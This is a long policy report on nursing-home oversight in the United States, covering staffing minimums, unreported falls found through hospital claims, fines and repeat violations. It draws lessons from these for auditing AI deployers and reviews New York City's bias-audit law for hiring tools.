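| Staff | Minimum hours per resident per day |
|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 0.55 |
| Nurse aides | 2.45 |
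| Any nursing staff, in addition | 0.48 |
| Total | 3.48 |

The rule also required a registered nurse on site around the clock. Homes averaged 3.76 hours in 2022, according to *Medicaid payment rates and nursing home staffing levels across ownership types* (2026), but the lowest tenth had less than 2.79.

Residents' advocates wanted more, and Consumer Voice's *RFI Comment Outline* (2022) cites a 2001 CMS study which found that homes needed 4.1 hours to keep residents from harm, including 0.75 from registered nurses. Providers argued that the workers did not exist. CMS had estimated that the draft rule would require about 12,600 more registered nurses and 76,400 more aides. The rule would therefore add about six aides for every registered nurse, although the evidence that extra staff help residents is stronger for nurses.

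The industry also argued that CMS had no power to set such a minimum, because Congress had already set a lower requirement for nurses by law. In April 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the main provisions, according to HHS OIG's *Analysis of Selected Nursing Facilities’ Use of Medicaid Reimbursement*. Congress then blocked enforcement until late 2034, and CMS repealed the minimum in December 2025. The court case was about the agency's legal powers, so its outcome is weak evidence of whether the minimum would have helped residents.

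### Staffing data that inspectors do not get

The older rule requiring a registered nurse for eight hours a day still stands. Payroll data could show which homes break it, but CMS makes only partial use of the data. HHS OIG's *CMS Use of Staffing Data To Inform State Oversight of Nursing Homes*, published in May 2025, found that CMS alerts state agencies to homes that report days with no registered nurse hours. It does not alert them to homes that report days with some registered nurse hours but fewer than eight. State agencies also learn which homes have one star for staffing, but not whether those homes are short of nurses or aides.

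HHS OIG recommended that CMS identify every home that appears to break the rule. CMS refused; it said the extra analysis would overburden state inspectors, according to LAO's *OIG Urges More Action on Nursing Home Staffing Data* (2025). That is a real constraint in states with long backlogs, but a list of likely violations could also save inspectors time by showing them where to look.

Nursing homes appear to respond to the threshold that CMS monitors. In 2018, CMS began cutting a home's staffing rating to one star if it had seven or more days in a quarter with no registered nurse. HHS OIG found that after the announcement, 27% fewer homes reported any such days, while 7% more reported days with some registered nurse hours but fewer than eight. HHS OIG considered this an improvement overall, and residents are surely better off with a nurse for four hours than with none. But a home that goes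 from zero hours to one avoids both the rating cut and the alert while still breaking the law.

### How auditors found the missing falls

Payroll records show staffing hours but not falls. Nursing home staff record falls in residents' clinical assessments, which CMS uses to publish the share of each home's residents who have had a fall with a major injury. The share for long-stay residents also counts towards the home's star rating, so reporting these falls makes a home look worse.

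HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) checked these reports against hospital bills. The auditors searched Medicare hospital claims for the year ending in June 2023 for admissions coded as involving both a fall and a major injury, such as a broken bone. They then used patients' Medicare numbers to find those who had left a nursing home within a day of the admission. A home must complete an assessment whenever a resident goes into hospital, so each of these falls should appear in an assessment. Of the 42,236 falls the auditors found, 18,369 were missing.

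The method works because hospitals record injuries to get paid and gain nothing by protecting a nursing home's rating. However, it can't detect falls that didn't lead to a hospital stay or that the hospital coded badly. It could also count a fall against a nursing home when the person fell at their own house the day after leaving, though such cases are probably few.

Homes with the best published figures were the least likely to have reported their falls. Homes with a published rate of 2% or lower had left out almost two-thirds of the falls in the hospital claims, compared with about a third for homes with a rate of 5% or higher. One large New York home had reported three of its 13 falls. Its published rate was 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%, and its overall rating was five stars.

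Underreporting can mislead families who are comparing homes. Suppose two homes each have 100 residents and six serious falls a year, but one reports five of them and the other reports two. CMS publishes rates of 5% and 2%, and the family picks the second home even though both had the same number of falls. The overall star rating doesn't help families identify underreporting, because five-star homes left out 45% of falls and one-star homes left out 43%.

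Homes left out 54% of falls among residents who had stayed 100 days or fewer, but 27% among longer-stay residents. Only the longer-stay residents' falls count towards the star rating, so the rating probably rests on better data than the 43% figure suggests.

HHS OIG did not find out why the falls were missing. Some homes may have concealed them. In other cases, staff may have sent a resident to hospital without knowing that a hip was broken, then failed to update the form. For-profit homes left out 45% of falls and government homes 33%, so the motive to look good may explain part of the problem. But government homes still left out a third of falls, even though they have no owners who could profit from a better record. The share of falls left out also ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC, which might reflect how well states train homes to fill in the forms.

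Other self-reported measures have similar problems. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) used hospital claims to check agencies that send nurses to patients' homes, and found that they had left out 55% of serious falls. Again, the agencies with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report falls. Academic researchers have found that nursing home assessments also omit some pressure ulcers and infections. Grabowski told McKnight's that most of the quality measures CMS publishes are self-reported and that CMS rarely audits them.

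CMS now plans to add hospital claims to the falls measure and has started to audit some homes' medical records. Half of the experts it consulted wanted to use claims only to correct the severity of falls that a home had already reported. The other half also wanted to add falls that appeared only in the claims, which, unlike the first option, would catch a home that reported nothing.

### What would count as staff hours for an AI deployer?

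The closest counterpart to staffing records in an AI deployment is the time people spend checking the system's output. The deployer's software could record how long reviewers spend on each decision, how often they override the system, and how quickly staff act on alerts. Unlike incident reports, these records don't depend on anyone admitting a mistake.

But these logs lack the main strength of payroll data, which is that entries can be checked against payments. A nursing home that invents a nurse's shift has to explain why it did not pay her, whereas a reviewer who opens a case and goes to lunch adds 40 minutes to the log without changing anyone's pay. An auditor can partly fix this by comparing the log with payroll. The bank in the earlier example paid its reviewers for 12 minutes per case, across 800 cases a week. If the log shows an average of 15 minutes per case, it includes at least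 2,400 minutes a week that nobody worked.

Override rates are harder to interpret because two teams with the same rate can have opposite effects on accuracy. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and two teams each override 50 of those decisions, a rate of 5%. The first team is right 40 times. It leaves ten errors in place and adds ten of its own, which lowers the total to 20. The second team picks cases at random. On average it corrects two or three errors and reverses 47 or 48 correct decisions, which raises the total to about 95.

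A high override rate might mean careful reviewers or a bad system, and a low one might mean careless reviewers or a good system. If a regulator set a minimum rate, reviewers would change a few easy cases to reach it, which is the kind of response CMS got to its rule on days without a nurse. Override rates are more useful as a warning. If the rate drops from 6% to 1% in a month and the system has not changed, the auditor should find out whether reviewers have stopped reading the cases.

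### Does human review improve decisions?

Staff hours became useful evidence once researchers had tied them to deaths. Measures of human review have much less behind them.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to help where people outperformed the system and to hurt where the system outperformed people. So requiring human review could make decisions worse on average where the system is more accurate than its reviewers. Review might still be worth having if it caught the rare, disastrous errors that an average can hide.

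Reviewers' skill may also decline while their hours stay the same. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the decline. If the doctors did lose skill, an auditor could not detect it from a log of review time.

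Speed of response has the most direct link to patients' survival. In 2022, Roy Adams, Katharine Henry and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on TREWS, a system that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjusting for how ill patients were on arrival.

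That result is closer to KFF's comparison of nursing homes than to the Danish study. Clinicians may respond faster on quiet wards, where patients also get better care in other ways, or to patients whose sepsis is easy to recognise and treat. A hospital could test the link by randomly assigning some wards an extra nurse to answer alerts and comparing deaths. None of these three studies shows how outcomes change when a deployer gives its reviewers more time per case.

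Until someone measures that, a regulator would be unwise to set a minimum number of minutes. In the Danish results, losing nurses appears to have increased deaths in nursing homes, where doctors were unlikely to notice problems the missing nurses would have caught, but there was no sign of this in hospitals. By analogy, reviewers' time should matter most, and should be studied first, where nobody else would catch the system's mistake, as when it wrongly scores a patient as low risk and the patient goes back to the waiting room. The analogy fails if reviewers cannot recognise the mistakes, however long they look.

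### Checking AI incident reports against other records

The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the provider and to the authorities. The nursing home evidence gives good reason to expect that many incidents will go unreported, and that some of the worst deployers will be among those with the fewest reports. If someone else records the same harm for a different purpose, a regulator could check the reports against those records, as HHS OIG did.

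| Deployer | Harm it should report | Independent record | Who is missing from that record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A patient scored as low risk who then deteriorates | Insurance claims and death records | Patients whose harm led to no further treatment |
| Benefits agency | A payment wrongly refused | Decisions of appeal tribunals | People who never appeal |
| Lender | A reliable borrower refused | Credit records of loans from other lenders | People to whom nobody else lent |
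| Employer | A qualified applicant rejected because of age or race | Discrimination claims | Applicants who do not suspect anything |

Self-reported harm is easiest to check at the hospital, because nearly every seriously ill patient is billed for care. It is hardest to check at the employer, where a regulator would do better to test the system directly.

Two lists can also give an estimate of the harm that neither contains. Suppose a hospital's incident file names 60 patients who came to harm after the system scored them as low risk. Insurance claims identify 50 such patients, and 20 people are on both lists. The hospital therefore reported 20 of the 50 cases in the claims, or 40%. If it was equally likely to report the cases that the claims missed, its 60 reports are 40% of the total:

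*total = 60 / 0.40 = 150*

The estimate of 150 assumes that the two lists are independent. The worst injuries are more likely to appear on both, which increases the overlap and would make the estimate too low.

Matching records is harder for AI-related harm than for falls. A hospital bill has a code for a fall, but it will not usually show that a nurse relied on an AI system's score. The regulator would need the system's log to learn which patients it had scored. Clinicians would still have to judge whether a better score would have changed anything, since some patients deteriorate regardless of their care. The match would produce a list of cases to investigate, and the hospital should have to explain each one missing from its incident file.

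Ranking deployers by the number of incidents they report would also be a mistake, because it rewards underreporting, as the published fall rates do. A regulator could instead publish the share of independently discovered incidents that each deployer had reported. The New York home, which reported three of 13 falls, would have scored 23% on that measure, and a home with more falls but honest staff would have scored higher.

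## What happens after a violation is found

Finding a fault does residents little good unless the home corrects it and keeps it corrected. Many of the worst American homes correct their faults, pass the next inspections and then relapse. Penalties are meant to prevent this, but most are small, and the most severe, closing the home, also hurts residents.

### From citation to sanction

For the lowered bed rail in KFF's example, a deficiency graded G, the home might promise in its plan of correction to check every bed and retrain the night staff. Inspectors would normally return to see whether it had done so. Meanwhile, the state agency would recommend a sanction to CMS, which makes the decision but usually accepts the state's advice.

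The usual sanction is a fine. Schumacher (2026), in *Just a Slap on the Wrist?*, counted 8,402 fines in 2023, worth $204 million and making up 74% of all enforcement actions. CMS can fine a home once for an incident or for every day until it complies. One-off fines averaged $10,170, and daily fines added up to an average of $30,720.

A daily fine encourages a home to correct a fault quickly. At $1,000 a day, a home pays $30,000 for a fault that lasts 30 days but $5,000 for one that lasts five. The charge stops once the home complies, so only the prospect of another fine discourages a relapse. CMS wants corrections to last, so it has widened its power to use both kinds of fine in cases that began on or after 31 March 2026.

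If a home has still not complied after three months, CMS must stop paying for newly admitted residents, and it can do so sooner. Losing these payments can cost a home far more than a fine. A home denied payment for ten new residents at $400 a day each loses $120,000 in a month. Yet LTCCC (2026) counted only 2,627 payment denials in about three years. Its figures imply about 14,800 fines over the same period, averaging $32,364. According to another of its 2026 data releases, about 7,000 homes, nearly half the total, received at least one fine.

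The risk of a fine depends heavily on the state. Illinois and New York each have about 4.5% of the country's nursing homes, but in 2023 Illinois homes received almost $30 million in fines and New York homes $3.4 million. Care may be worse in Illinois, but a study cited by Schumacher found that a home's chance of a penalty often depended more on its state than on its care, and that most serious violations never led to a fine.

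Schumacher also compared the fines CMS issued to 3,745 homes in 2023 with the homes' revenue from patients. For more than half of the homes, the year's fines totaled less than 0.25% of that revenue, or less than $25,000 for a home that takes in $10 million. For 225 homes, the fines exceeded 2%. The comparison leaves out payment denials, and some of the fines may have been reduced on appeal.

### Why CMS rarely closes a home

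CMS's strongest sanction is to end a home's Medicare and Medicaid contracts. Few homes could stay open without them, and the residents of a home that closed would have to move. If a home has 80 residents and nearby homes have 30 free beds, 50 people must move further from their families. Residents with dementia may need a specialist unit with enough staff.

CMS gave these reasons for caution in HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS's Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes* (2025). An owner can reason the same way, so the threat is weakest where no good home nearby can take a bad home's residents. State agencies disagreed about how cautious to be, and one asked whether residents might get better care if a bad home closed.

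Appointing a temporary manager replaces the people in charge of a home without moving its residents. The manager can hire and fire staff, change procedures and control the home's money. But CMS says it lacks qualified candidates and that its inspection budget has not grown. From 2013 to 2022, it appointed temporary managers at three homes in the Special Focus Facility programme, which covers the persistently worst homes. Twelve homes in the programme got a state monitor, who watches over corrections but does not run the home.

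### Which citations changed care

Chen and Dillender tested whether 14 kinds of citation improved the care they concerned. For each kind, they followed homes that received the citation between 2017 and 2019, after at least two years without it. They compared the change at these homes with the change at homes that did not receive it from 2015 to 2021. If compliance rose by six percentage points at cited homes and by one point elsewhere, the estimated effect would be five points. In most cases the two groups followed similar trends before the citation, which makes the comparison more credible.

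| Reason for the citation | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No registered nurse for eight hours a day | Compliance with the rule | Improved |
| No qualified full-time social worker in a home with more than 120 beds | Whether the home employed one | Improved |
| Poor vaccination procedures | Flu and pneumonia vaccination | Improved |
| Late updating or sending of residents' assessments | Timeliness | Improved |
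| Poor prevention or care of pressure ulcers | Residents with ulcers | Appeared to improve |
| Too few nurses for residents' needs | Nurse hours | No clear effect |
| Unnecessary physical restraints or sedating drugs | Use of either | No clear effect |
| Failures in pharmacy services or medication reviews | Pharmacist hours | No clear effect |

After a citation for lacking a registered nurse, homes became more than five percentage points more likely to meet the eight-hour rule. This improvement cut violations by over 40% and lasted at least two years. The results held when the researchers left out the two weeks on either side of each inspection, so homes were not improving their staffing only around inspections.

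Chen and Dillender suggest that citations work better when the rule is precise. A manager who does nothing after being cited for not having a nurse for eight hours can expect another citation. If the rule only requires "enough" nurses, the manager can dispute the violation. Larger penalties may also help. The pressure ulcer rule is fairly vague, but citations under it tend to have high severity grades, which can bring heavier fines.

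The pattern is consistent with this explanation but does not test it directly. The researchers had no record of the fine for each citation, so they inferred penalties from scope and severity. Some outcomes are also poor measures of the problem. For example, a pharmacist could review medicines more carefully without working longer. The vaccination figures come from forms that homes fill in themselves, so better record-keeping might explain part of the gain. The nurse result is more reliable because it comes from payroll data.

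Citations rarely improved anything beyond the cited problem. The main exception was that citing a home for either updating or sending assessments late led it to do both on time. Other homes within five miles of a cited home did not improve.

If deployers respond similarly, a hospital penalised for a bad alert threshold would fix the threshold but not its poor staff training, and nearby hospitals would change nothing. This comparison fails when the fault lies in shared software, because one finding could lead the developer to fix it for every customer.

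### Homes that pass and relapse

LTCCC's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025) describes "yo-yo compliance", in which a home fails an inspection, corrects its faults to keep its public funding, and then fails again. The Special Focus Facility programme exists to break this pattern. It has 88 places, and another 440 homes are candidates. To graduate, a home must get through two standard inspections in a row, and any complaint inspections, without a serious deficiency, which in this programme generally means one graded F or above. CMS aims for every home to graduate within two years, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Special Focus Facility Program Nursing Homes, 2013–2022* (2025).

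HHS OIG found that 318 of the 495 homes that graduated from the programme between 2013 and 2022, or 64%, had a serious deficiency again within three years. Of those 318, 38% were cited for immediate jeopardy and 22% for abuse. An Ohio home that spent 20 months in the programme had 25 serious deficiencies in the three years after it left. State agencies put 17 graduates back in the programme, one of them twice.

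Despite the 64% figure, the programme may have improved some homes from terrible to below average. In each of the three years, about a third of graduates had a serious deficiency. That yearly rate is not far above the 28% of all homes in KFF's count that had a finding of actual harm or worse, although the two counts use different cut-offs. To measure the programme's effect, researchers would need to compare its homes with similar candidates that never got a place.

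HHS OIG blames the relapses partly on CMS's reliance on fines, which do not require a home to change how it works. CMS fined 86% of the homes it sanctioned during the programme, with a median of $9,750. It gave only 37% a directed plan of correction, which tells the home what to change, and required staff training at 15%. One home stayed in the programme for more than three years and received 11 fines and no other sanction. CMS also failed to increase the penalty in a quarter of the cases where its own policy required it to.

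CMS used directed plans and training much less often than fines, both at the homes that relapsed and at those that kept their improvements, so the mix of sanctions cannot by itself explain why some homes relapsed.

Staffing is another possible explanation. Three years after graduation, homes that had kept their improvements provided 3.87 hours of nursing per resident per day, compared with 3.56 hours at those that had not. The extra nursing time may have helped, or better managers or more money may have led to both the higher staffing and the better results.

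Seven owners had at least 10% of their homes in the programme at some point between 2015 and 2022, compared with 4.1% across all owners. CMS can act only against individual homes, so an owner can be penalised at one without consequences for the others. CMS rejected HHS OIG's recommendation to use ownership information in the programme, saying it first had to consider whether and how to do so.

One state and its worst homes signed agreements that required specific steps, such as hiring an outside consultant or changing staffing. Nearly all of the state's homes in the programme kept their improvements. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one state with few such homes.

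CMS revised the programme in October 2022. A home can no longer graduate if it has more than 12 deficiencies on any inspection, and CMS now monitors graduates for three years. HHS OIG's data end in 2022, so they cannot show whether the changes work.

### Compliance on paper

In *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) offer a broader explanation for corrections that do not last. They studied inspections in the United States, England and Australia over about two decades and found widespread "ritualism", which means following regulatory procedures while losing sight of their purpose.

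In one American home, inspectors required staff to add goals to residents' care plans, so staff wrote goals that nobody could fail, such as a resident keeping food out of a purse on three days in seven. Illinois once paid homes partly for meeting care goals every three months. Managers there reprimanded staff for setting ambitious goals, and one nurse set a resident the goal of attending Bible study once a week, which the resident already did. Elsewhere, homes wheeled sleeping residents into activity sessions because inspectors counted how many residents attended.

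In a New York test of how consistently inspectors worked, inspectors were instructed to judge the care of a pressure sore from the resident's chart. One inspector watched the care itself and found that the sore was getting worse. The evaluators counted this as a departure from the instructions and a cause of unreliable results.

Precise rules worked best in Chen and Dillender's study, which seems to conflict with this account. But a precise rule can change whatever it measures, and the benefit depends on whether that measure matters to residents. The Danish evidence on nurses and survival suggests that having a nurse on duty matters, while sending a form within seven days may do little for anyone's care.

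An AI deployer could easily correct a finding on paper without fixing the problem. Suppose an auditor finds that a hospital's nurses accept the system's advice without reading it. The hospital adds a box where nurses must explain each decision. Within a week every box contains the word "reviewed", but the nurses still miss the same errors. A better check than counting completed boxes would be to give the nurses the same test as the loan officers, using wrong recommendations from old cases, before and after the correction.

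### Persuasion or heavier penalties

Braithwaite and colleagues recommend a pyramid of responses. The regulator starts at the bottom, where it should settle most cases, and climbs only if the organisation does not improve:

1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. A civil penalty, such as a fine
4. A criminal penalty
5. Suspension of the licence
6. Permanent loss of the licence

At first the regulator assumes that the manager wants to comply, and uses persuasion. If persuasion fails, it assumes that the manager weighs the advantages and disadvantages of complying, and uses penalties. If penalties also fail, it assumes that the manager cannot or will not comply, and removes the power to do harm. Healy and Braithwaite (2006) add in *Designing safer health care through responsive regulation* that the regulator should be willing to return to milder measures once the organisation complies.

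Some evidence supports starting gently. Braithwaite and colleagues report that Australian homes improved more after visits from inspection teams that gave a lot of praise, even after accounting for other differences. The threat of sanctions improved compliance only among calm directors of nursing, and was associated with worse compliance among more emotional ones. These findings come from surveys and inspection records rather than experiments, so other differences between homes could still explain part of them.

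Persuasion may also work because good care can save money. The book cites a study of 705 homes in five American states, in which homes with better care had lower costs and higher profits. A manager who did not know this might need advice more than a fine. Schumacher describes a 2020 editorial in which a medical society argued that fines take money away from care, and cites an estimate that 21% of homes make no profit.

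One argument for heavier penalties is that homes pay little now. A California chain with revenue in the tens of millions of dollars paid only a few thousand in fines while its violations continued for years. Chen and Dillender's results are also slight evidence that costlier citations work better.

Bupa's nursing homes in Australia show the risk of escalating enforcement slowly. The Conversation's *Bupa’s nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis* reports that 45 of the company's 72 homes failed health and safety standards, and that residents' health or safety was at serious risk in 22. Inspection reports and warnings over months and years produced little change. The regulator had also withheld funding from 13 homes and banned them from taking new residents, so even moderately heavy sanctions can fail.

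Little research directly tests whether fines deter violations by nursing homes. Worse homes get more fines, so a simple comparison could make fines look harmful even if they help. CMS often imposes several sanctions together, so it is hard to tell which one worked.

Until there is better evidence, the pyramid is a sensible approach for an AI regulator, which will seldom know at first whether a clinic misunderstood a rule or ignored it to save money. If the fault returns after the clinic gets clear advice, misunderstanding becomes a less likely explanation. But the regulator will have trouble persuading clinics at the lower levels if it cannot credibly use the upper ones.

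### How large would a fine have to be?

A deployer that cared only about money would comply when:

*chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > cost of complying*

California's SB 1119, on companion chatbots that children can use, allows penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation. Suppose an operator would have to spend $2 million to follow the law's rules on responding to a child in crisis, and ignoring them would affect 1,000 children. The maximum penalty would then be $15 million.

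The state must discover the violation and prove it was intentional. If the chance of discovery is 20% and the chance of proving intent is then 50%, the chance of a penalty is 10%. The expected penalty is $1.5 million, so the operator saves $500,000 on average by breaking the law.

| Chance of discovery | Chance of proving intent | Children affected | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 1,000 | $1.5 million |
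| 30% | 50% | 1,000 | $2.25 million |
| 20% | 50% | 2,000 | $3 million |
| 20% | 50% | 100 | $150,000 |

Raising the chance of discovery to 30% would make compliance the cheaper choice without any change in the law. The penalty grows with the number of children, so the operator of a popular chatbot risks far more than the operator of a small one. Small operators are also exempt from audits until 2032, which makes their violations less likely to be discovered.

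Illinois's SB 315 caps the penalty for a developer's first violation at $1 million. If complying cost $2 million, the fine alone would not make compliance worthwhile, even if the violation were certain to be discovered.

These calculations leave out lawsuits, lost customers and managers' own sense of duty, all of which encourage compliance. They also assume the maximum penalty, which a court may not impose. Raising fines has limits because a company can't pay more than it has, and a large fine on a public hospital could leave less money for patients, as critics say of fines on nursing homes. More frequent audits would avoid these problems, though someone would have to pay for the audits.

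### Is suspending an AI system a more credible threat?

Closing a nursing home forces its residents to move, but if a regulator suspends a bank's loan-scoring system, loan officers can decide applications themselves, though more slowly. Where staff can still do the work, a regulator could credibly threaten suspension after one serious failure.

The threat of suspension weakens as the deployer depends more on the system. Suppose a benefits agency receives 5,000 claims a day and has 50 caseworkers, who can each handle 20 a day without AI. If the regulator suspended the system, the agency would process only 1,000 claims a day, leaving 20,000 unprocessed after a five-day week. Families would wait for money they needed, so the regulator would hesitate for much the same reason as CMS does.

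Suspending an AI system can be even harder than closing a nursing home if many deployers use the same system. When one nursing home closes, others nearby may have free beds, but if a regulator suspended a model used by every hospital in a region, no neighbouring hospital could take over the work. A faulty system may also be safer than relying on unaided staff. If the system misses 10 of every 100 deteriorating patients and unaided staff would miss 15, switching it off would mean missing five more.

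A deployer could protect itself from suspension by cutting the staff who used to do the work. Regulators could require each deployer of a high-risk system to keep a fallback and test it, perhaps by working without the system for one day every three months. The auditor would then know how large a backlog a suspension would cause.

Partial suspensions would also help. A regulator could stop a deployer from using its system at new sites, much as CMS can refuse to pay for a nursing home's new admissions. It could require people to decide cases instead of the system for the group that the fault harms, such as older job applicants. It could also order the deployer to return to the last version that passed an audit, whereas a nursing home can't go back to its earlier staff. Returning to the old version won't work if the supplier has withdrawn it or if it has a security flaw.

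### Checking a corrected fault after the next update

A corrected AI system can fail again even if no one neglects it. Suppose a hospital lowers its alert threshold from 60 to 30 after an audit. Six months later, the supplier releases an update that changes how scores are calculated, and patients who used to score 35 now score 25. The threshold is still 30, as the correction plan required, but the system misses those patients again.

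The auditor should save the cases that revealed the fault and rerun them after every update that could affect the result. Software engineers call this regression testing. If the original audit found 40 patients the system had missed and the new version flags 39 of them, the correction probably still works for similar cases.

However, a supplier that has seen the 40 cases could adjust its system to pass them, so the auditor should keep some cases secret and add others from recent logs. If the system flags 39 of the 40 old cases but only 70 of 100 new patients who deteriorated, the correction was too narrow. The auditor should also include patients who stayed well, because a useless system that flags everyone would still catch all 40.

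The auditor needs to make further surprise visits to find out whether nurses have gone back to ignoring alerts. Gandhi and colleagues found that nursing homes cut staffing as soon as the last revisit ends, so a deployer should not know which follow-up visit will be the last. The auditor also has to actually make these visits. HHS OIG notes that in an earlier study, state agencies did not always verify nursing homes' corrections as CMS requires.

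When a fault returns, the regulator should treat it as a repeat violation and impose a stronger sanction, even if the software has a new version number. It should define a repeat by the effect on people, such as the same kind of patient going without an alert, rather than by the code that caused it. Otherwise, every update would clear the deployer's record.

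## New York City's audits of hiring tools

In 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 applies to the employers that use the software, which makes it the closest thing yet to a real-world test of mandatory third-party audits of AI deployers. So far few employers have published an audit, and the city has done little to check whether the others were required to.

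### Which employers the law covers

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias in the past year. The law applies to jobs based at least partly in a city office and to remote jobs attached to one, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Employers can still use unaudited software to search a bank of CVs or choose whom to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

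The department, which enforces the law, also wrote rules that narrow its scope. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), software counts only if the employer does at least one of these things:

- relies on the software's output alone
- gives that output more weight than any other factor
- uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement

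Under New York City's law, an employer needs an audit if it gives a software score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision and gives a recruiter's rating and a written test 30% each. If the employer keeps the same software but changes the weights to 35% for the score, 35% for the rating and 30% for the test, the score no longer outweighs every other factor. The law then doesn't apply, as long as the score never overrules the other factors.

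Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test. They do not have to report their decision to the city, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it.

### The audit, the notice and the fine

The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also must not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the city does not approve or assign auditors. A vendor can commission an audit of its own product for its customers to use, though each employer remains responsible for making sure that a valid audit exists.

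Employers must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of their website and keep it there for six months after they last use the tool. They must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice of the tool's use and of the characteristics it will assess. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, if one is available, but the rules do not require employers to offer one.

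The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe about $547,000.

Local Law 144 does not require a hiring tool to achieve any particular audit result. An employer whose tool shows a large gap between groups can publish the figures and keep using it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

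### What an impact ratio measures

The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio:

*impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group*

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test.

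A ratio of 0.75 means that women in this group of applicants advanced at three-quarters of the men's rate, but it does not show why. The tool might penalise career breaks, or the men who applied might have had more relevant experience. The gap could also be due to chance. With only 100 applicants of each sex, a tool that treated both sexes alike would produce a difference at least this large about 14% of the time. With 1,000 of each and the same rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

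A high ratio does not show that a tool works, either, because software that picked applicants at random would also score close to 1. Auditors only have to compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could still have perfect ratios.

For tools that score applicants, the rules define a group's "scoring rate" as the share of its members who score above the median. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women do. The audit would report that the women's rate is 0.92 times the men's. But few employers interview half of their applicants. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 14 men and six women, the women's interview rate is 0.43 times the men's.

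Combining data can also hide a problem. The rules let auditors pool records from several employers, and those employers need not have been filling the same type of job. In this invented example, a tool strongly favours one race for each job:

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Warehouse worker | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
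| Both jobs together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

Auditors of real tools may miss such gaps. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role (reported in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

### Looking for the audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a determined job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer, searching the employer's website and its pages on two job sites. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. The researchers then checked what the students had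 found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit, and only 11 had published both documents. But the others did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or might be hiding an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like this, where an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is complying. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

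Another employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

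An employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it. A published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a federal discrimination case, which might cost far more than a city fine that the employer will probably never receive. If employers think this way, the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are, just as nursing homes that don't report falls look safer than they are.

### What the published audits contain

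Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, although more than 98% use software to manage applications, according to an industry report. Such software often, but not always, includes automated screening, so the gap does not measure how many companies broke the law.

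Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. The department set no standard for test data, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, while another's data produced identical selection rates for every group. Ratios calculated from such data may have nothing to do with how the tool treats real people. In the remaining 9% of reports, the researchers could not tell what kind of data the auditor had used.

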